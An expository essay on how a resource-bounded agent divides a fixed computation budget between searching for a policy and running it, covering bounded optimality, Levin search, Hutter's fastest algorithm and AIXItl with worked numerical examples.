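# Dividing a fixed computation budget between searching for a policy and running it

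## A bounded agent, its policy and its budget

In decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and has to choose an action, such as a shopper, a chess program or a machine that sorts mail. Under the standard theory, the agent should choose the action with the best expected result. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) traces this theory back to the statistician Leonard Savage. The theory leaves out the computation needed to find that action, which I. J. Good and Herbert Simon were among the first to take into account. This computation matters for a *bounded agent*, which can do only a limited amount of it before it must act.

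A bounded agent divides a fixed computation budget between searching for a good general rule of behaviour and applying a rule to the case in front of it. Writers disagree about how to divide it. Some would choose the whole program before any input arrives. Others would give search a fixed share of the computation, or would have the agent look at the input first and then decide how long to think. Still others would have the agent settle its rule early in its reasoning, so that other agents can predict it.

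### Input, policy and expected utility

Suppose a machine receives a whole number smaller than 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) and must answer "prime", "not prime" or "pass". A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and a pass earns $1. Halpern and his co-authors use this example repeatedly. The number is the *input*, the observation the agent receives before it acts. The *computation budget*, T, is the number of computing steps available for search and execution together.

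A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every input the agent might receive. Barto's definition in *Reinforcement Learning* also lets the rule be random, with a probability for each action in each situation. A policy can be thought of as a table or a program. As a table, a policy for the prime-number problem has 2^40 rows, each pairing a number with an answer. As a program, it may take a few lines that divide the number by every integer from 2 up to its square root and answer "prime" if none goes in evenly.

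Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, separate the agent function, the abstract table, from the agent program, which runs on a particular machine. The distinction matters when time is limited, because for many tables no program on that machine can produce the right entry in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but only after its time had run out. Their standard, bounded optimality, therefore ranks only programs that the machine can run.

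To compare policies the agent needs a *prior*: the probabilities it gives to the possible inputs, and to anything else it is unsure of, before the input arrives. A uniform prior here gives each number one chance in 2^40. The *expected utility* of a policy is its average payoff under the prior:

EU(π) = Σ P(x) · u(x, π(x))

The sum runs over the possible inputs x. P(x) is the prior probability of x, π(x) is the action that policy π gives for x, and u is the payoff. For instance, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected utility of 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $800. *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) makes the payoff also depend on the computation the program uses. In its version of the problem, the program has 2^20 steps (a little over a million) to answer, and a right answer after that is worth nothing.

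An agent with unlimited computation can apply the formula without difficulty. The sum has one term for each input, and the policy's answer for one number doesn't affect the payoff for another, so the agent can fill in the table row by row. It can fill in every row beforehand or wait for its number and fill in only that row, with the same result. *Updateless decision theories* (Yudkowsky, 2016) makes this point about normal problems, where choosing a policy without first updating on the input leads to the same behaviour as updating and then choosing an action. Whether the agent chooses before or after seeing its number starts to matter when computation is scarce, or when somebody else responds to the policy itself.

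Limited computation also creates a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probability theory does not cover. An agent given the number 999,999,999,989 knows its input perfectly but may not know that the number is prime. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not computed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which one could work out by thinking, without any further observation.

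Garrabrant and his co-authors also explain why the usual rules of probability fail here. If the digit is in fact a 7, that claim follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so an ideal reasoner would already be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Halpern and Pass avoid this problem by including "impossible" states in the prior, in which a composite number counts as prime or a program halts sooner than it really does. The agent can then assign probabilities to whether its number is prime and to how long each test will take.

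### Three uses of computation

*Policy search* is computation that compares candidate policies by their expected results over all possible inputs. The *search share* is the fraction of the budget used for policy search. *Decision-time deliberation* is computation about a single input, done after that input arrives. The agent also needs steps to run the policy, which means applying the chosen rule to the input.

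In the prime-number problem, policy search would mean comparing several testing programs for speed and accuracy across the whole range of numbers. Running the policy would mean executing the best one on 999,999,999,989. Deliberation would be any further reasoning about that number, such as noticing that it equals 10^12 − 11 and asking whether that form helps. Deliberation and running can overlap, because a policy can require deliberation. For example, "Look ten moves deep, then play the best line" is a policy for every chess position, and running it means thinking about the current one. Policy search differs from both because the agent can do it without the input.

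Finding a policy and running it can take vastly different amounts of computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every tick, each cell takes the sum, modulo two, of its own value and its right-hand neighbour's. The task is to find a given cell's value after, for example, 1,024 ticks. Simulating the row tick by tick takes 524,800 cell updates. But when the number of ticks is a power of two, most of the terms cancel, leaving the cell's starting value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to its right, modulo two. A program using this shortcut moves along the row once and adds two bits. The shortcut works for every starting row, but someone must first discover and verify it, which Sunehag treats as a separate task with its own computational demands. Halpern and Pass also list the difficulty of finding a program among the burdens an agent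 might bear, although in the prime-number problem they count only running time.

A search that ignores the input scores each candidate policy by its average utility over all the inputs it might meet, and keeps the one with the best score. A little under 4% of the numbers below 2^40 are prime, so under a uniform prior the policy that answers "not prime" to everything has an expected utility of about $925, against $1 for always passing. A short search could easily stop there. But the policy loses $1,000 on every one of the roughly 41 billion primes in the range, so its high average doesn't help an agent that has been given one of them, such as 999,999,999,989.

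Sunehag's formal search works the same way. It runs every routine up to a fixed length on a finite collection of tasks, adds up the work each routine needs, and keeps the one with the smallest total. A plain exhaustive method is among the candidates, so the selected routine never needs more total work than that method. It may still need more work on a particular task, and reducing the total work on the collection doesn't guarantee a reduction on later tasks.

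### A budget of 100 steps

An invented example puts numbers on the trade-off. An agent has T = 100 steps. If it spends s of them on policy search before the input arrives, it finds a policy of quality 1 − e^(−s/20). Quality here is the share of the best possible payoff that the policy would earn if the agent could run it in full. Early steps of search improve the policy a great deal and later ones very little. The other 100 − s steps go to running the policy, with any deliberation counted in, and running it on this reduced allowance earns the fraction (100 − s)/100 of its quality. The value of the division is therefore

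V(s) = (1 − e^(−s/20)) × (100 − s)/100

The value is zero if the agent spends no steps on search, because it has no policy worth running, and also if it spends all 100, because it has no steps left to run the excellent policy it found. With s steps of search, the value is about 0.35 at s = 10, 0.54 at s = 30 and 0.46 at s = 50. It peaks almost exactly at s = 30, about 30% of the budget.

The peak comes where one more step of search gains as much by improving the policy as it loses by leaving less time to run it. At s = 10, another step gains about 0.027 and loses about 0.004, so the agent should keep searching. At s = 50, another step gains 0.002 and loses 0.009, so the agent has searched too long. The curve is fairly flat near the top, where 20 steps of search give 0.51 and 40 give 0.52.

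The 30% is a product of the assumptions, and changing them one at a time moves it a long way.

| Change to the example | Best number of search steps | Search share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 30% | 0.54 |
| Slower search: quality 1 − e^(−s/50) | 40 | 40% | 0.33 |
| Faster search: quality 1 − e^(−s/5) | 14 | 14% | 0.81 |
| The agent already has a policy of quality 0.5 | 19 | 19% | 0.65 |
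| The policy needs only 40 steps to run in full | 60 | 60% | 0.95 |
| Ten inputs, one policy, 1,000 steps in all | 77 | 8% | 0.90 per input |

Slow search calls for a larger share of the budget, but the best share never exceeds one half as long as the agent starts from nothing, search has diminishing returns, and each step taken from running reduces performance by the same amount. The share goes higher only when the policy needs few steps to run, as in the row where 40 steps are enough. An agent that already has a policy of quality 5/6 or better should not search at all. The last row matters most for agents that act more than once. The agent searches once and uses the result on all ten inputs, so it can search for more than twice as many steps while giving search a much smaller share of the whole budget.

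This assumes that the agent knows both curves, which it rarely does. *Computational Limits*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a similar agent, whose answer improves as it thinks but which is penalized for every moment of delay. In that example, the agent should act after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess. *Computational Limits* adds that an actual agent typically does not know how much a little more reasoning would help, and that working this out may use up time it could have spent reasoning. Halpern and colleagues similarly say that an agent in practice does not know running times in advance.

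Learning exactly how fast its search improves can leave the agent worse off than guessing. Metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to do and when to stop, uses the same budget as everything else. In the 100-step example, suppose the agent uses 10 steps to learn how fast its search improves. The best division of the remaining 90 yields about 0.47. If the agent had guessed instead and missed the optimum by 10 steps in either direction, it would have got at least 0.50.

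The example also leaves out other agents. If somebody can predict the policy and acts on the prediction, the payoff on one input may depend on what the policy would do on another, so the agent can no longer fill in the table row by row. Thinking longer before choosing a policy can then do harm. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes that the agent choose its policy after a small amount of reasoning, early enough for a weaker predictor to follow the choice. The policy then determines how to use whatever the agent computes later. The proposal gives no principled rule for how little reasoning the agent should do before choosing.

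Views on how to use the budget therefore differ on how much an agent loses when it searches for a policy without the input it will face, and on how early in its reasoning it should fix the policy.

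## Choosing the whole program before any input arrives

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, proposed that a person treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. This decision seems to lead to others, since a rotten egg would spoil the omelet and the cook would then need a different breakfast. Savage instead has the cook choose among plans such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if it turns out rotten", which cover every contingency and so leave no later decisions to make.

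Savage summed up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap", which he contrasted with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Statisticians follow the first proverb when they decide how to analyse an experiment before gathering any data. Savage saw some truth in both, because planning ahead takes time and most of the situations a person could prepare for never arise.

Taken to its limit, the first proverb would require a person to choose one policy today, in full detail, for the rest of his life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could do the planning, even for a picnic or a game of chess, not because the person might later regret the plan. He kept the principle for what he called small worlds, problems simplified until one can plan for everything in them. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if it is always feasible to look before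 leaping. Savage had no general rule for picking a small world and suspected that there might not be one.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, interprets the restriction strictly. In a small world, the agent has worked out in advance what it would believe after any piece of news. It can't do this in a large world, and it would be foolish not to think again when something happens that it had not thought through.

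A plan can be a short program, like trial division in the prime-number problem. The best argument for planning ahead therefore assumes a planner who chooses a program, rather than Savage's planner, who goes through every state and every policy.

### Ranking programs instead of actions

Even an agent with unlimited computation can choose badly if it judges actions one at a time. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock imagines an agent that must move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Both loads fit, but carrying them together may damage the springs. If moving both is valuable enough, the overloaded trip is the best single trip, so an agent that ranks single trips will choose it, even though two separate trips would be better.

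Limited computation gives a second reason. Russell and Subramanian compare four standards of rationality. A *perfectly rational* agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, which no real agent can do in an interesting environment because working out the action takes time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns the action that was right when it began to think. A chess program that searches to the end of the game meets this standard, but it may take 10^50 times too long. An agent with *metalevel rationality* finds the best sequence of computations for each decision, counting the time they take. But finding that sequence also takes computation, and is often harder than solving the original problem. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves hardness results for three versions of this task.

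The fourth standard, *bounded optimality*, ranks programs because every action and computation comes from a program, and the program is what a designer controls.

This change of standard alters the outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. If two players with unlimited computation play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham Neyman for the case where each player instead chooses a simple machine with limited memory to play every round. If the number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an almost fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

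The formal definition of bounded optimality has three ingredients. The *environment* E consists of a set of states, a rule for how the agent's actions change the state, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives. The *architecture* M is the machine. At each time step it takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept, and returns a new internal state and an action, which may be "nothing yet". The *agent program* l is any member of L_M, the set of programs that can run on M. If the designer gives environment E the probability p(E), and V(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when l runs on M in E, then a bounded-optimal program is

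l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E)

The environment keeps changing while a program computes, so slowness hurts its performance. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score against a given set of opponents. Russell and Subramanian admit that they do not know which one.

Pollock argues that most real situations have no best plan. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to office 1 or office 2, and office 1 is easier to reach. "Deliver to office 2, then recharge the battery" is still better than "deliver to office 1", and "deliver to office 1, then recharge" is better again. For almost any plan of limited scope, adding another errand to a rival plan makes the rival better. A plan for the rest of the agent's existence would leave no room for extra errands, but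 even an agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for 2^300 situations, or about 10^90. Pollock concludes that optimality makes sense only in toy problems, where someone has limited the alternatives in advance.

The first part of this argument doesn't refute bounded optimality. A finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and each one governs the agent for as long as it runs, so at least one program must do as well as any other. A good program also doesn't need 10^90 entries, as another of Pollock's examples shows. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, and each is greasy with probability one half. Pressing a block's button costs $2 and removes the block for certain if it is clean, but only with probability 0.1 if it is greasy. Each removed block earns $100. The agent has 300 chances to press, and between presses it may pay $1 to look at the table.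 Pollock counts about 10^744 reachable states of knowledge, yet people see at once that they should press each button once and never look. The first press on a block is worth $53 on average, while a second press on a block known to be still there is worth only $8. A very short program can carry out this plan.

The second part of the argument is harder to answer. Pollock grants that general descriptions can shorten a plan, but finds it preposterous that a real agent could find the best plan for the whole world. He proposes that the agent instead make small plans, merge them into a "master plan" and compare master plans by expected value. Das, in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, supports bounded optimality as a goal but notes that the definition needs a set of problems that the agent expects to face, and that it is not obvious how to choose them. The formula above represents this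 choice as p(E), which has to be supplied from outside.

### A mail sorter with a deadline

In a narrow enough setting, a designer can find the best program exactly. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The machine has several reading procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected payoff from following its recommendation. A program is a sequence of these procedures. When time runs out, the machine follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

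If the deadline is known, the best program runs a single procedure, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If each second instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time. If letters arrive at unpredictable intervals and the machine cannot detect the deadline until it arrives, it may be better to run a quick procedure first, so that the machine has something to act on if time runs out early.

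In their small example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first ten seconds. The seven-second procedure finishes in time in 30% of cases, so its expected quality is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one gives an expected quality of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. The five-second procedure alone also gives 0.25, so here the sequence only ties with the best single procedure.

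The simulation used 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second and 99% after five. When letters arrived at six a minute, the most productive rate, the best sequence of networks beat the best single network by about 7% with the same computing power. Its lead grew as the arrival times became more variable.

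The designer finds the best sequence by dynamic programming, a method that builds the best long sequences out of the best short ones. The work grows as n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. For the 40 networks, this takes about 1.3 million elementary steps, which use none of the sorter's running time because the designer completes them before the first letter arrives.

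The most serious weakness of bounded optimality as an account of how to divide a budget is that its definition counts every step a program takes while running but leaves out the search that found the program. This hardly matters for the mail sorter, since at six letters a minute one search serves 8,640 letters a day. It matters much more for an agent that faces a single decision and must do its own searching, because the whole search then serves only that decision.

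Russell and Subramanian also prove a result for machines that learn their procedures from experience. If each procedure is within ε of the best available, and the machine estimates their qualities to within ε_q, then with high probability the resulting program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2ε_q. But the learning algorithm runs outside the agent, so this result also leaves the computation spent on learning out of the agent's budget. Marcus Hutter's algorithm, by contrast, searches for programs on the same machine that runs them.

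### The best policy can give a wrong answer

By Bellman's principle in dynamic programming, the best policy takes a best action in every state, so an agent with unlimited computation can rank either policies or actions. A post titled *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* gives an example in which the two methods give different results when computation is limited. It uses a hash function, which scrambles a string and is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The agent receives a scrambled string of 512 bits and must guess how many times the digit e appears in the original string, written in hexadecimal (base 16).

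The expected number of e's is 8, because each hexadecimal digit takes four bits and 512 bits therefore make 128 digits. The post gives 32 as the natural guess, from dividing 512 by 16. A commenter also noticed that SHA-3, the hash function in the post, can give different strings the same output, so "the original" may not be unique. The comments suggest replacing it with a random permutation, a randomly drawn table that gives each 512-bit string its own 512-bit output. The agent can look up the output for any string, but it cannot look up which string produced a given output.

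Always answering 8 is right about 14% of the time, and no program that a real machine could run does noticeably better. A program that tries 2^40 strings has a 2^40 in 2^512 chance of finding the original, and its failed attempts provide almost no information about the remaining strings. Storing answers in advance barely helps either, because eight megabytes can hold only 2^17 strings of this length.

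The post's author, however, made the example by writing down the original string and then scrambling it. The original contains ten e's, so the author happens to know that the right answer for this input is 10, while the best feasible policy still answers 8. The designer could add a special case to correct the program's answer. But this input comes up only once in 2^512 draws, so if the extra lines worsen its performance at all on other inputs, they make the program worse overall.

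The post concludes that only a whole policy can be called boundedly rational, not a single action. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the program never receives the author's lucky knowledge. If hints sometimes came with the input, a good policy would scramble the suggested string once to check it, and would answer 10 when given the author's string as a hint.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, give a general condition under which Bellman's principle still holds for a restricted class of policies. They score a policy by its probability of succeeding at least once. Suppose one policy is the best in the class, but after some history another member of the class would do better from there on. One can then splice the two into a policy that follows the second after that history and the first everywhere else. The spliced policy does better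 overall, which contradicts the assumption that the first was best.

The argument works only if the spliced policy also belongs to the class. If memory is limited, it may not, because it may have to remember more than either original policy. McGregor and colleagues give a counterexample that depends on such a limit. The special case for the string with ten e's would be a splice of this kind, and a program that already fills its memory has no room for it.

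### Charging for the program

Russell and Subramanian fix a machine and rank the programs that fit on it. Halpern and colleagues set no such limit and put a price on computation instead. The agent chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, and its utility depends on how complex that machine is as well as on what it does. For machine M, state of the world s and input t, let O(M, s, t) be the machine's output and C(M, s, t) its complexity. The expected utility of choosing M is then

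EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

In the formal version of the prime-number problem, missing the deadline subtracts 10 from the agent's score, so a late right answer scores 0 instead of 10 and a late pass scores −9 instead of 1. The agent may therefore do better by using a quick, rough test and passing when unsure than by using a slow test that is always right.

If the agent could choose its machine after receiving the number, the best choice would always be a trivial machine that prints the correct answer, "prime" or "not prime", and stops. But the agent doesn't know which of these two machines it needs. One remedy, which Halpern and Pass had used in earlier work, is to make the agent choose before it sees the number, so the machine has to do well across all the numbers it might receive. The "impossible" states in the prior are another remedy.

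When computation lowers an agent's score, behaviour that looks like a bias can be the best policy. Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent can read a series of signals about it before guessing. Halpern and colleagues show that if reading each signal lowers the score, the agent will stop after a certain number and ignore the rest. As an invented example, suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, reading it subtracts 0.02 from the score, and a right guess adds 1. An agent that goes with the majority of five signals is right 84% of the time and scores 0.737 on average. Reading seven raises its accuracy to 87% but lowers its average score to 0.734. The five-signal policy will sometimes ignore later evidence that would have changed the agent's guess, much as people give too much weight to first impressions.

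Halpern and colleagues leave the complexity measure open, so it could include the difficulty of finding the program, which would bring policy search into the formula. But an agent can hardly know how difficult a program is to find before looking for it, and comparing all the machines takes further computation that nobody has counted.

### Unknown deadlines and a fourfold speed-up

Exact results about bounded optimality are few. Russell and Subramanian concede that they have built only very simple agents and that the strict standard is probably hard to meet when the choice of programs is wider. Their way round this comes from complexity theory, which ignores constant factors when it compares algorithms. A program l is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if some constant k and some threshold n₀ exist such that

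V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here n measures how complex the environment is, V* is a program's worst result over environments of that complexity, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. With a fast enough machine, the program does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine. The definition uses a faster machine instead of allowing the program more time because these programs determine when they stop. The fastest algorithms of ordinary complexity theory, those that no rival beats by more than a constant factor, are a special case.

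The looser standard allows a general method for unknown deadlines, which Russell had worked out earlier with Shlomo Zilberstein. The designer takes a program suited to a deadline of 1 time unit, another suited to 2, then 4, 8 and so on. The agent runs them one after another and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose the deadline falls at time t. The first program designed for a deadline of at least t takes less than 2t to run, and all the earlier programs together also take less than 2t. The agent therefore completes this program in less than 4t, or in less than t on a machine four times as fast.

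With the three mail-sorting procedures, the series begins with nothing, then runs the two-second procedure twice and the seven-second one once. This takes 11 seconds in total. If the deadline is again equally likely to fall anywhere in the first ten seconds, the values are as follows.

| Program | Original machine | Machine four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Best sequence for this deadline | 0.25 | 0.58 |
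| Doubling series | 0.16 | 0.55 |

Russell and Subramanian's guarantee compares the doubling series on the fast machine (0.55) with the best sequence on the original machine (0.25). In their mail-sorting simulation, the series on the fast machine also sorted more letters, more accurately, than the best sequence on the original at every arrival rate. But an agent with a fixed budget cannot switch to a faster machine. When both programs run on the same machine, not knowing the deadline reduces the value by about 4% if the machine is fast and 36% if it is slow, because the seven-second procedure never finishes in time on the slow machine. The guarantee does not limit this kind of loss.

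The method also needs a signal to stop. A warning as the deadline arrives is enough, but if each second of delay lowers the answer's value by a fixed amount, the program needs a target quality for its answer. Russell and Subramanian leave out deadlines that come with no warning.

The asymptotic standard is a good response to the scarcity of exact results, because it lets designers build large systems out of parts. Zilberstein and Russell showed how to quickly divide a known running time among parts connected in a tree, and the doubling method extends this to unknown deadlines. The standard does much less to address the complaint about how much computation search takes, because the designer still has to find a series of programs that are each good for their own deadline. If these programs are themselves only asymptotically optimal, the speed-up needed is four times the largest of their constants.

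## Splitting the machine between search and execution

Bounded optimality doesn't count the search for a program against the agent's budget. Leonid Levin, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed systems that do count it, because the same machine searches for programs and runs them. Most of these systems give search and execution fixed shares of the time. Their designers prove that such a system takes at most a constant factor longer than the best program, sometimes plus a constant number of steps. How useful this guarantee is depends on the size of the constants.

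### Levin search

*Levin search*, which Levin published in 1973, applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as splitting a large number into two factors, where multiplying the factors checks the answer. It runs every possible program on the number at the same time. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the machine's time, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of it and an 11-bit program half as much. The fractions add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. The machine checks each answer a program gives and stops at the first correct one.

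If p alone would take t steps to find and check the answer, the search takes at most 2^(l(p)) · t steps. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this is about a billion. The search doesn't require knowing beforehand which program will succeed. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first published in 1984) states that no method for such problems is faster by more than a constant factor. The factor 2^(l(p)) counts as constant because it depends on the program, not on the size of the number to be split.

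A real computer has to run the programs one after another. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works in rounds of 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. In a round of T steps, each short enough program starts over and runs for T · 2^(−l(p)) steps. All the rounds together take less than twice as long as the last one, which leads Chedid to a bound of 2^(l(p)+1) · t. This bound assumes that the successful program gets exactly the time it needs in the last round, but it may get almost twice as much. A safe bound is therefore 2^(l(p)+2) · t, four times the bound for running all the programs at once. The doubling series for unknown deadlines loses the same factor of four.

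Levin search runs every program on the actual input instead of searching for a policy, so it accepts a program that prints the right factors for this number and fails on all others. Halpern and Pass had to rule out such trivial programs, but they do no harm here because the time spent finding them counts toward the search's total. A program that prints a typical 40-bit answer is about 40 bits long, so it gets about a trillionth of the time.

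The factor 2^(l(p)) is the main weakness of the method. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite". The factor is also hard to avoid. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, studies searches that learn about a candidate program only from a score, such as how much of a target sequence it reproduces, and counts Levin search among them. In one example, the program has k unknown settings with two options each, and every combination except the right one scores zero. A search by score needs at least (2^k + 1)/2 trials on average, or about 550 billion for k = 40. It is slow because it uses the target sequence only to score candidates. All the settings can be computed directly from the first number in the sequence, with a few arithmetic operations for each.

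Knowledge about the problem can make up for this. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that a model that shortens the description of a solution by Δ bits makes the search 2^Δ times faster. Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of search saved requires at least one bit of built-in structure. In LevinTS, a method from *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), the knowledge comes from a policy that assigns probabilities to sequences of actions. The upper bound on search time depends on the probability the policy assigns to sequences that reach the goal.

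### Hutter's 10/10/80 split

Levin search is of little use when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) gives the example of multiplying two matrices, for which he knew of no check quicker than the multiplication itself. His algorithm checks programs instead of answers. It starts from a specification, which may be a slow program that gives the right answer for every input, and looks for proofs that other programs always give the same answer. The algorithm runs three processes side by side.

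| Process | Share of the machine | What it does | Uses the actual input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | 10% | Goes through all proofs and lists each program proved to match the specification on every input within a stated time bound | No |
| Bound evaluation | 10% | Calculates the time bounds of the listed programs for this input and notes the program with the lowest | Yes |
| Execution | 80% | Runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time, until it finishes | Yes |

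A time bound is a formula for the maximum number of steps a program can take. For example, the standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes at most 2n³ steps. For n = 1,000, calculating this bound takes a few operations, while the multiplication takes about 2 billion. Some bounds take much longer to calculate, so the algorithm works on all of them in parallel and gives larger shares of the time to shorter programs and formulas, as in Levin search.

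Suppose the list contains the standard method and Strassen's method, whose bound is c · n^2.81 for some large number c. The standard method's bound is smaller for small matrices and Strassen's is smaller for large ones, so execution switches to the method with the smaller bound for the given matrices. The restarts make this possible by preventing a slow program that began early from occupying the machine until it finishes.

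Only the proof search is policy search in the strict sense. A program must be proven correct on every input to get on the list, which is a stricter standard than performing well on average. This excludes programs that are fast and correct on the matrices at hand but fail on others, as well as programs that are always correct but have no proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, objects that requiring correctness on every input wastes time when the agent cares about only one.

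### Where the factor of 5 comes from

Let p be any program that provably matches the specification, and let t_p(x) be its proved time bound on input x. Hutter's theorem says that the algorithm finishes within

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p, x) + c_p

steps, where time(t_p, x) is the time needed to calculate the bound. The numbers c_p and d_p depend on p but not on the input. As inputs get larger, c_p stays the same, and the time needed to calculate the bound usually becomes negligible compared with the bound itself. The algorithm is then at most five times slower than the fastest program with a proof, even if nobody knew of that program when the algorithm started.

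The factor of 5 comes from the restarts and the 80% share. Suppose the best program is already on the list and its bound is t. Execution finishes, at the latest, in the first run longer than t. By the same arithmetic as for unknown deadlines, all the runs together last less than 4t steps. Execution gets only 80% of the machine, so this takes less than 4t/0.8 = 5t steps of machine time. If each run is r times as long as the last, the 4 becomes r²/(r − 1), which is smallest when the runs double in length. It is 4 for r = 2 and 4.5 for r = 3.

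If proof search and bound evaluation together take a share s of the machine, the factor becomes 4/(1 − s). A smaller share brings the factor closer to 4 but delays the discovery of good programs. A search process that gets a tenth of the machine takes ten times as long, and the restarts can delay the final answer by another factor of four, so Hutter's constants c_p and d_p both contain a multiplier of 40. If proof search and bound evaluation split s equally, the multiplier is 8/s.

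| Share of proof search and bound evaluation together | Factor on running time | Multiplier in the constants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 16 |
| 20% (Hutter's choice) | 5 | 40 |
| 1% | 4.04 | 800 |

Hutter could not get the factor below 4. According to Schmidhuber, Hutter later told him privately that it can be made arbitrarily close to 1. Repeated restarts at a constant rate of growth cannot achieve this, because they multiply the running time by 4 even without any search.

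The shares matter so little because the theorem is about very large inputs. Unlike the agent with 100 steps, Hutter's algorithm runs until it has an answer. On a large enough input, the search finds the best program early in the run, and almost all the remaining time would go to execution under any split. An agent with a fixed budget T gets a guarantee from the theorem only if T is larger than the whole bound, including c_p.

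### A proof of 100 bits

The constant c_p is 40 · 2^(L+1) multiplied by a term that grows as L², where L is the length in bits of the proof about p. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) proofs of up to L bits, and checking each takes about L² steps. A proof of 100 bits would fit into about a dozen typed characters. Even so, if checking it takes exactly 100² steps, c_p comes to

40 × 2^101 × 10,000 ≈ 10^36 steps.

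A computer that does 10^18 steps a second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to do 10^36 steps. The standard method of multiplying matrices would take that many steps only for matrices with about 800 billion rows. With a proof of 1,000 bits, which is still very short for a proof about a program, c_p is about 10^309.

Changing the split does not help. Cutting the two search processes from 20% to 1% of the machine multiplies c_p by 20, about the same effect as making the proof four bits longer. The proof search does not use the input, so it can continue from one input to the next, and the agent incurs c_p only once. This does not help much at this scale, because 10^36 steps spread over a million inputs is still 10^30 steps per input.

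At ordinary budgets, then, the algorithm does little more than protect against a large slowdown. If the specification is itself a program, the algorithm runs it until the proof search finds a proof. An agent that never finds one therefore takes at most five times as long as it would have taken to run that program alone.

Hutter notes that such large constants don't necessarily make an algorithm useless, since researchers have applied Levin search successfully despite its large factor. He suggests replacing the exhaustive enumeration of proofs with a better theorem prover, which could make c_p much smaller, though the theorem doesn't give the size of the reduction.

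### AIXItl

The algorithms of Levin and Hutter solve one problem at a time, and each problem has solutions that are definitely correct. Hutter also proposed AIXI, a model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an unknown environment. AIXI considers every environment that a program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a version, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl competes with every policy whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per cycle. A cycle is one action followed by one input.

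AIXItl can't try out each policy for a lifetime, so every policy must output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. A policy with inflated estimates would win every comparison, so before the first cycle AIXItl checks every string of a fixed length l_P as a possible proof and keeps only the policies proven never to overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs all the remaining policies on the full history and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. A policy that exceeds t steps gets an estimate of zero for that cycle.

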